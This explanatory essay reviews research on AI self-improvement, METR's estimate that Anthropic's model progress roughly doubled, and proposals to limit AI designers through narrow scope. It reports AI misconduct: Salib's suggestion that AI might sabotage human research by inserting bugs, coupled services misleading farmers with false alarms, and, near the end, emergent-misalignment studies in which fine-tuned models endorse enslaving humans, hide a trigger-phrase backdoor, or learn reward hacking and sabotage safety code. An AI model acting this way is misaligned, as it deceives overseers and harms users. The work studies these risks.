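Say the crop-disease designer starts at a quality of 0.70 and its ceiling is 0.90. It has 0.20 left to gain, so it can't improve by 0.01 per round for more than 20 rounds. If it keeps improving forever below that ceiling, its gains must shrink towards zero. But if every round adds at least some fixed amount, quality must eventually pass any ceiling.

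The authors checked the algebra with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But the safety argument also depends on assumptions that Lean can't check. One is that quality has a maximum at all. Two more concern agents that rewrite their scaffold while the language model stays the same, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does:

- Rewriting the scaffold can bring new changes within reach. For example, an agent might write a script for isolating tests, and this might let it check repairs that it couldn't check before.
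- The model still sets an ultimate ceiling that no scaffold can raise.

If both are true, freezing the model guarantees that improvement will stop eventually, but not that it will be slow or steady before then. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that auditors should watch for changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. Even if the set of changes keeps growing, self-improvement may not run away, because the gains can still shrink.

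The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds because it describes progress per round, however long each round takes. A designer that finishes each round in half the time of the last could reach its ceiling within two weeks. Whether the gains shrink also depends on the scale used to measure them. If the designer's error rate falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, its accuracy rises by 5 points and then by only 2.5, even though it halves its mistakes each time. And if the ceiling is far above human ability, progress would level off too late to help.

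### What the data on coding agents can't show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also tested agents that revised their own software repairs. The agents had four rounds for each of 55 tasks. With Claude Sonnet, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over the three revisions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. A fixed ceiling would produce this pattern, but there are simpler explanations. As agents solve the easy tasks, only hard ones remain, and the average still includes the solved tasks, which can't improve further. The test also didn't involve agents revising themselves.

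A second dataset covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. In 70% of the sessions with several saved changes, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one change to the next. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools showed the same pattern. People normally make large changes first and polish later, so the decline isn't evidence that AI agents are running out of reachable changes.

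Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate these explanations, but they haven't run it. It would keep the model fixed and give it better and better scaffolds, the last of which would let it write and keep its own tools. It would measure whether each scaffold lets the agent solve new tasks or only solve the same ones sooner.

One of their findings is relevant to the idea of hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. They compared 30 runs using two models from one company and a few different prompts. Of the 55 tasks, there were 23 that most runs failed and some that no run solved. They call this nearly the weakest possible test of diversity, since the runs were so similar. But copies of one model would be at least as similar, so a thousand of them could be much less useful than a thousand varied researchers.

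### Limits on prediction, ideas and testing

Some sceptics think they can rule out a runaway, or show that it is very unlikely, without measuring today's systems. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort put into improvement divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

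Benthall points out that recalcitrance may grow too. Suppose a system with intelligence *Q* applies *Q* units of effort against a recalcitrance of 10 + *Q*/2. At *Q* = 20 it gains one point a month, and at *Q* = 980 it gains 1.96. However intelligent it becomes, its gain never reaches two points a month, so there is no explosion.

He then argues that recalcitrance really is high for prediction, which is an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways:

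- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but without evidence it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can get better data, but for this it has to interact with the world.

These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't show that current systems are near them. An AI system might become a million times more efficient before it reached the limit of its hardware, which would be enough for a runaway. His analysis also allows for improvement through faster hardware and better data, and he accepts that his argument isn't decisive.

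His best argument is the one about data, though its strength depends on what the AI designer is studying. A designer studying how to train networks can produce its own data by training more of them, but to learn how potato blight responds to a new climate, it has to wait for field observations.

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against a runaway partly on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find and that a single scarce input can limit progress even when the others are plentiful. The growth models include both effects, so neither is enough to rule out acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, past progress doesn't make further progress accelerate when the number of researchers stays fixed. That supports Thorstad as long as people do the research. If AI does it, the number of researchers grows as the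 technology improves, and the outcome depends on whether that number grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

The computer scientist Peter Bentley has emphasised that more complex systems need more testing, which takes time. This fits the finding that smaller gains take more tests to confirm. Testing is a serious obstacle to improving advice about planting dates, where each test lasts a season, but a much smaller one when a designer can test its changes on thousands of programming tasks in parallel.

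### Would a capable AI refuse to build its successor?

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), written by a law professor, disputes an assumption in the usual case for a runaway, that an AI system with almost any goal would improve itself because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that a more capable successor might have different goals, and would then threaten the system that built it for the same reasons that advanced AI might threaten people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act.

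An AI can't ensure that its successor shares its goal just by training it with the same reward. Suppose that training rewarded an AI for making paper clips, but it learned to pursue bending metal into that shape. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor finds that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to pursue casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it would use up the metal that the first AI wanted to bend, so a far-sighted AI would not train it.

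Salib considers three abilities: improving oneself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. He expects AI to recognise the danger first, because even people who can't build AI understand it. He expects it to learn to improve itself next, and to learn to give a successor the right goals last. If the abilities came in that order, AI would pause its self-improvement at about human level until it could build a successor safely. If giving a successor the right goals turned out to be easy, AI wouldn't need to pause, but people could probably do it too.

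This is a good objection to the assumption that self-improvement is in every AI system's interest, but it may not apply to automated AI designers. Salib says his argument doesn't cover tools that have no model of their own goals, and he considers it a serious danger that people might use such tools to improve AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies itself because its developers wrote a loop that makes it do so, is much closer to such a tool than to a far-sighted agent protecting its goals.

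The argument is also strongest when the successor needs new training, because training can change a system's goals. An agent that adds an early-stopping routine to its scaffold keeps the same language model, so it has less reason to expect its goals to change.

Salib also acknowledges that people might keep improving AI even if AI systems refused to. He suggests that the systems might then sabotage human research by adding bugs to code or corrupting data. If so, self-improvement might not run away, but only because AI had already escaped human direction in another way.

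### Would a fast loop also become more general?

Even if a loop accelerates, the improvement may be quite narrow. Eth and Davidson define a doubling of software by its effect on further AI research. In their model, software can double ten times without AI becoming any better at medicine or farming. But they assume the loop starts with AI able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company, so the system is already fairly broad at the start.

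Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become extremely good at improving training algorithms, and those algorithms could make it even better at improving them, with little effect on other work.

A loop can also be too narrow to keep going. If the designer gets better at speeding up code but not at inventing new kinds of network, its progress will eventually stall when there is little code left to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore list narrowness as a possible bottleneck. It is unclear how broad a designer has to be to avoid this, but it probably depends on how many kinds of improvement AI research requires.

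Whether speed leads to generality should depend on which part improves. Language models learn from varied text, and when training gets cheaper, developers can build larger models. Eth and Davidson note that GPT-3, which was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. A loop that keeps making language models cheaper to train would probably make them more general too, even if nobody aimed for it.

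Changes to a scaffold may spread much less. Even between two sets of programming tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over unevenly.

If an AI system that designs crop-disease detectors improves only its routine for compressing leaf classifiers, it could go through a hundred revisions in a week and still be unable to answer questions about planting dates. If it improved the language model inside it instead, it might get better at both tasks.

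## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. But people still run the research, and the public can't see most of METR's evidence.

### METR's access to Anthropic

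Cunningham and colleagues had to estimate AI's effect on research from public benchmarks and engineers' reports, and they asked AI companies to publish better data. METR saw such data in private. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to prepare METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

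Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes much of the assessment on his blog thezvi, lists the data that METR saw. They included:

- benchmark scores, even for models that Anthropic hasn't released
- records of how efficient its training methods had become
- the computing power it used for training
- staff numbers, and which people were responsible for which advances
- the amount of code staff produced and the cost of running AI agents
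- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done by itself

Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR had free use of Anthropic's models but took no payment from the company. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

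### Two years of progress in one

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = (points gained per year since October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler description, that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

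Some of this evidence comes from models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could still argue that Anthropic made one big jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace.

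The result also depends on the method of analysis. METR tried other reasonable choices and got estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading.

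METR also thinks Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example above were 14 points a year instead of 10, 19 points would be an acceleration by a factor of only about 1.4.

Even a correct figure would apply only to well-specified tasks, because the benchmarks in the index have answers that are easy to check. For example, models' progress in diagnosing leaves from photographs could double in speed while their progress in advising farmers on planting dates stayed at the same pace.

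Taking all this into account, most of the METR staff on the project estimated the pace at "around twice" that of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. All of METR's analyses point to some acceleration, so that finding is fairly solid, but the factor of two is much less certain.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

An AI company could also speed up by expanding its computing power faster than before. METR had data on the computing power Anthropic used for training, and is confident that faster growth in that computing power did not cause the speedup.

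Even so, computing power may still matter. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and its models gain 10 points a year. If the gain rises to 19 points while compute keeps tripling, something other than compute must explain the extra 9. But if the company had stopped buying computers, its models might have gained far less than 19. METR's finding also covers only training, while AI companies use a lot of computing power to run experiments and agents.

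METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By simple addition, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, AI supplied 80 points of the 100% increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was before. If the pace has risen to only 1.3 times what it was, AI has added about 24%. METR cites interviews and surveys in support, which it finds consistent with AI use having doubled the pace, though hard to interpret.

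METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress on benchmarks even if people did all the research behind it. Separating such advances from AI's own contribution requires knowing who or what made each advance. METR had some records of this, but readers can't check how it used them.

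AI seems to contribute mostly as an assistant. METR reports that it can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions could come soon.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than METR does. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

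Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup can differ from the company's. For example, an engineer who spends half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments would finish only about 1.85 times as many projects if she wrote code 12 times as fast. An accurate answer of 12 would therefore be compatible with METR's estimate of 2.

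In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey about the use of Claude provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

A separate survey by METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answers were that AI had multiplied speed by 3 and value by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. METR expects speed gains to overstate gains in value, since people may use AI for work they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. Participants thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR doubts that the true gains are that large.

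The amount of code written is easier to measure than productivity but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into the shared version that everyone uses as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues this implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, but presents this as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. The argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, contributors merged only 4 times as much useful code.

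*My picture of the present in AI* gave a lower estimate earlier in 2026. It put the speedup in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller.

The estimates for 2026 thus range from 1.4 to 12, but nearly all have risen over time. People may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but unless they exaggerate more each year, the upward trend is better evidence than any single figure.

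### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted evidence. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

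Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also said the information is commercially sensitive.

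Publishing a detailed list of what works would help competitors, but more than one outside group could still see the evidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena it, which would let other people check METR's judgement without giving competitors the details.

Private material can change how readers understand a public claim, as two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that the true one could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement accurately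 summarized the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

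Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. McCandlish promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks". The analysis could settle some of these questions if it includes the measurements Anthropic removed from METR's report.

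### What the companies measure themselves

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic calls this measure the R&D Automation Index. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work belongs in this category, so the index would be too high if those models overestimated their own contribution.

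The index measures a share of work rather than a speed. Suppose the 26% refers to the time people would have needed, and Claude now does its part instantly. If the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). To double its research speed, Anthropic would also need AI assistance to substantially speed up the work that people lead. This fits what METR heard in its interviews.

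OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (2026). In September, the company announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

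| Measure | What it counts | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI growth | Scores on well-specified tasks | METR, with Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| R&D Automation Index | Share of research work that Claude leads | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
| Research intern | Ability to do well-defined tasks of a few days | OpenAI | Reached in September |
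| Slack polls | Staff's guesses about their own productivity | Anthropic's staff | About 12 times |
| Merged code | Amount of code per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2021–2024 level |

Only the first row measures how fast the models improve. The others measure what AI contributes to the work, and that contribution could grow a lot without speeding up progress much if something else, such as computing power for experiments, is in short supply.

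Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argues that OpenAI's models have not been improving on real research tasks. If he is right, this seriously weakens the case for expecting full automation soon, because such tasks are much closer to the work to be automated than most benchmarks are.

Naam wrote in September, before METR published its results for Anthropic's unreleased models, and he and METR were looking at different companies. But they could both be right even about the same company. The AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, and Kirgis and colleagues found in their NeurIPS experiments that agents could do all the engineering for a research paper and still produce bad research. Such agents would help engineers a lot, and their company's models might improve faster, even if the agents' scores on whole research projects barely changed.

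Naam's reading is also a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extends Anthropic's data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining three quarters of the work will be about as easy to automate as the first quarter was. But companies will probably automate the easiest work first, and METR found that AI still can't do the most important parts of training by itself.

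### Is the loop self-sustaining?

Anthropic now has a loop of recursive self-improvement in the broad sense that Claude helps people build the next Claude, which then helps build the one after. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its scaffold but not the language model inside it, whereas each round at Anthropic can also replace the model. But people and AI make the improvements together, and people still direct the research.

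METR's result can't show whether this loop would keep accelerating without more people or computers, because it measures progress while both were growing. Some of the feedback also comes from customers. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for computing power, and Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year. If that growth stopped, progress might slow even if Claude remained just as helpful.

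A faster pace doesn't prove recursive gain either. If Anthropic runs ten times as many agents but improves its models only twice as fast, each improvement may be taking more machine-hours than before.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But it isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the details. The evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the feedback has become strong enough to matter. The speedup may have been a single jump, as people learned to work with much better assistants, or the start of a series of jumps.

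For now, Anthropic's situation is between the two extremes, and closer to people working faster with AI. It isn't a runaway, because that would also require changes to come faster than people can direct them. The amount of merged code is a warning sign. If staff merge 8 times as much code per day, they must be spending far more time reading it, reading each line less carefully, or leaving much of the reviewing to AI.

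A version of the swap test could measure the feedback directly. Anthropic would give two equally good teams the same computers, let one use the latest Claude and the other last year's, and compare the models each team had trained after six months. A company racing its competitors has little reason to make half its researchers use an old model for that long.

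## Does limiting systems to narrow, customised tasks reduce the risk?

Limiting AI systems to narrow tasks does little to prevent a runaway if the AI that designs them is free to improve itself. Limits on the designing AI can lower the risk a lot, but some are much more effective than others.

### Five ways to limit a designer

Scope can limit a system's tasks, its knowledge, its actions and resources, its self-modification, or how long it works before starting afresh.

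The most obvious limit is on tasks. If the crop-disease designer accepts only requests for leaf classifiers, it is less likely to develop abilities that nobody asked for, and customers can't order anything dangerous from it. But this doesn't limit how fast the designer improves itself, so its self-improvement could still run away.

Limits on knowledge can be very reliable. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that a system can't perform a task that requires information it lacks, and can't pass that information on to other systems either. If the service keeps its test photographs on a computer the designer can't read, the designer can't train on them. Limiting the general knowledge of a language model trained on a large part of the internet is much harder, and often undesirable. Drexler gives the example of a translation system, which does better with some knowledge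 of history, chemistry and psychology, even though its task is still only to turn one text into another.

Limiting an AI designer's actions and resources might mean giving it one folder to write in, no internet connection and $500 of computing per project. These limits mainly reduce the damage it can do. They also slow self-improvement, but progress can still accelerate on a fixed set of computers, as in Eth and Davidson's growth model.

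Limits on self-modification address the risk of a runaway most directly. The service might let the designer edit its notes and search settings, but not its language model, its permissions or its acceptance test. If this leaves a fixed set of possible changes, improvement must eventually level off, though perhaps only once the designer is highly capable. A designer that can't change itself at all could still build a better designer, but someone would have to install it.

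Finally, the designer might have to finish each project within a week and begin the next from its original state. It would have no time for long plans, and its mistakes couldn't build up between projects. The reset also removes the write-back step, which self-improvement depends on. But resetting is somewhat wasteful. If the early-stopping routine saves 30 machine-hours per project and the designer does 50 projects a year, forgetting it adds about 1,500 machine-hours a year. An engineer could avoid most of that by reading the routine once and installing it by hand.

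### Improvement without a self-improver

Drexler makes the most detailed case for building AI out of limited parts. He starts from how people develop AI. They design training algorithms, create benchmarks, search for architectures and test applications, and none of these tasks requires a system that can do everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these. AI would then speed up its own development without any single program improving itself, whereas earlier writers had often pictured a runaway as a single agent that rewrites itself.

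He calls the result "comprehensive AI services". Each service performs a bounded task for a client, and some of the services develop new services.

The crop-disease designer could work this way. One service would collect photographs, another would propose networks, and others would train the networks and test them on phones. A development service would occasionally build a better version of the training service, and engineers would test it before replacing the old one. The designer as a whole would keep improving without any part of it editing itself.

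Drexler argues that narrow, customised systems should be safer, partly because each released version is a fixed piece of software that developers can test thoroughly before anyone uses it. Self-driving cars already work this way. They send their experience to a central system, which trains a new version for all of them. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, so letting each car learn alone would be a mistake.

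He also argues that strongly optimising a system for a bounded task makes it narrower. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because extra seats would slow it down. Similarly, he says, if developers penalise a system for the computing power it uses, training should remove abilities that its task doesn't need, leaving no spare capacity for planning world domination. Because the services are separate, developers can also use some to criticise or attack the proposals of others.

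None of this would make progress slow. Drexler considers automated research the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He expects people to stay in control because basic research, such as finding a better training algorithm, doesn't need to affect the world directly, and because people would guide the development of each application.

That division may not hold, because a better way to train leaf classifiers might also improve the training of the designer's own language model. If the services adopted hundreds of such advances a week, people could approve every application and still not understand what the system behind it could now do.

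### One model behind many services

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, agrees with many parts of it but argues that it neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Drexler's report gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task.

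Foundation models weaken the argument about optimisation. TinyCNN, the small leaf classifier, can only classify leaves. But a chatbot that answers farmers' questions about leaves is probably a general language model instructed to discuss only plants, because adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training a good narrow one. The instruction doesn't remove the model's other abilities.

A reader commenting on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that AI is heading towards one huge system that acts as a single entity. This doesn't follow from the use of a single model, because its copies can have separate memories, instructions and permissions, and need not act together. But the copies share the same blind spots, so a reviewer built on the same model as the designer is a weaker check than Drexler's proposal needs.

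### Protected goals and bounded tasks

Some proposals would allow a very capable system but limit how it can change or what it pursues. AERA, the architecture that learned to conduct interviews, is meant to work on almost any task, but it can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations. Nivel and colleagues protected this part because a system that could rewrite it might escape the constraints its designers set. They describe AERA's autonomy as limited by its mission, architecture, resources and knowledge.

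AERA has broad tasks but protected goals, while a leaf-only designer that can rewrite all of its code has a narrow task and nothing protected. AERA's arrangement seems better for maintaining human direction, provided that the goals are right. If the service protected the goal "report as few diseased leaves as possible", the designer could learn to make classifiers that miss disease, and it couldn't correct the goal.

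Yudkowsky suggested limiting the goals themselves in notes for the website Arbital. His "task-directed" AI carries out a series of limited orders instead of pursuing a long-term aim. "Keep blight out of the district" is a poor order because there is always more monitoring and spraying to do. A better one is "Deliver a classifier under three megabytes by Friday, for at most $500", because the system can finish it and then has no reason to do more.

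He also described AI that people build from algorithms they understand, and that doesn't modify itself extensively. Such a system might get its power from a very large computing cluster, while people monitor the problems it works on. These designs could be extremely capable, so a bad or misunderstood order would still be dangerous. But they avoid the risk that a system turns into a different one between being tested and acting.

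### Fast improvement at one game

Game-playing programs are the best evidence that a system can improve very quickly without becoming more general. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in Go. Playing against itself then raised it from professional to superhuman level, as the essayist Gwern recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

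This was a powerful feedback loop, since each improved player produced better games for the next one to learn from. It stayed within Go because almost every part of it was limited. The network received only board positions and could only choose moves, the rules never changed, and people had written the learning procedure. The scoring was also nearly perfect, so a program couldn't win by exploiting mistakes in it.

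The AI researcher Richard Ngo observes in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that people had expected such achievements, including chess, to require much more general systems. But the games are unusually favourable cases because a computer can simulate millions of them, while the crop-disease designer can't simulate how a real harvest will respond to its advice.

The learning method was also less narrow than the networks it produced. AlphaZero, the next program in the series, used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

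### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that specialised systems are better, whatever their effect on safety. If this is right, companies will choose narrow systems out of self-interest.

The argument for narrow systems relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. To do well, an algorithm needs assumptions that suit the problem. A system also has limited resources. If the crop-disease designer has 1,000 machine-hours, it can use them all on cassava or 10 on each of 100 crops. Training on several tasks can also make a network worse at each, because the tasks compete for its capacity. The main practical example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting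 the shapes of proteins because its developers built and trained it for that one job.

The theorem doesn't settle which kind of system is better in practice, because the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. A network that has learned to ignore shadows on cassava leaves has probably learned something useful about coffee leaves too. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that some large models send each input to specialised groups of weights. Such a model still has a broad scope if it answers any question a user asks, even if it is specialised internally.

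Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this position confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems with the time and memory they actually have. That may be true, but being very good at the problems people care about would be enough to make a system dangerous.

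Their proposed goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence" further weakens the case for limiting scope. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. Although they reject the word "general", it would count as general AI by the usual standard. It would also closely resemble an automated designer that can make a specialised system for anyone. Their argument for narrow products therefore gives no reason to expect that the system designing them would also be narrow.

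### A narrow product from a general designer

Suppose the owners of the crop-disease designer start taking orders from anyone. A bank orders a fraud detector, a hospital wants software that reads X-rays, and a call centre needs speech recognition. Every product is narrow, but the designer has to understand each request and find a way to meet it. Drexler himself equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, so by his standard this business relies on general intelligence.

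His answer is that a pool of services can have that intelligence without any single system needing it, much as a city can produce almost anything although no one person in it can. He also distinguishes learning from competence. People may call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well, but in AI, learning and competence can be in separate systems. The designer can build a speech recogniser for the call centre without being able to understand speech.

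Limiting an AI designer to narrow, customised products reduces the risk as long as the products go only to customers. If the designer can also add them to its own scaffold, it could become much more general after a few hundred orders, even though every customer bought a narrow product. The owners could prevent this by requiring an engineer's approval before the designer uses any of its own products, or by running a separate designer for each trade. Separate designers would cost more, and if they all ran on the same language model, they would be separate mainly in their tools, records and permissions.

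### When narrow parts combine

Drexler's services are together meant to cover every task, with one service coordinating the others, so a customer might hardly notice the difference between them and a single general agent. Drexler accepts that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

A small version of this could happen on the farm. One service might be scored on how many photographs it collects, another on how many farmers respond to its messages, and a third on how accurately it predicts next week's photographs. If false alarms get more responses, the second service would come to send more of them. Frightened farmers would then take more photographs and be easier to predict, which would raise the other two scores. Together the services would push farmers to photograph healthy leaves all day, though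 each does only its own job. Testing any one of them alone might reveal no problem.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably become superhuman in many ways before any single system does. But he thinks Drexler underestimates how much the services will converge into something like one agent with its own goals. Even if the services model describes the first stage well, it may fit less well once AI becomes truly dangerous.

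Developers can reduce this problem by restricting which services may use which others. Drexler also suggests monitoring the pattern of requests. A system that organises food production would reasonably call on services for cooking and delivery, but a request for a service that makes neurotoxins should trigger a warning. This could catch strange combinations without anyone needing to understand how each service works internally.

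It would be less effective against combinations in which every request looks normal, such as the false alarms. The amount of testing also grows quickly as services are added. Ten services form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Narrow parts make a system safer when they have few connections to each other, and the coordinator should be limited at least as tightly as the services it directs.

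### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained undisclosed security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none.

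They also trained a comparison model on secure code, and it showed no such change. Another was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, and it hardly changed either. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect. The original model seems to have learned something more like a willingness to harm the user. Another version misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so a developer who didn't know the phrase could have tested it and found nothing wrong.

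Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with different training data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights.

An experiment at Anthropic is closer to what might happen to a self-improving designer. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

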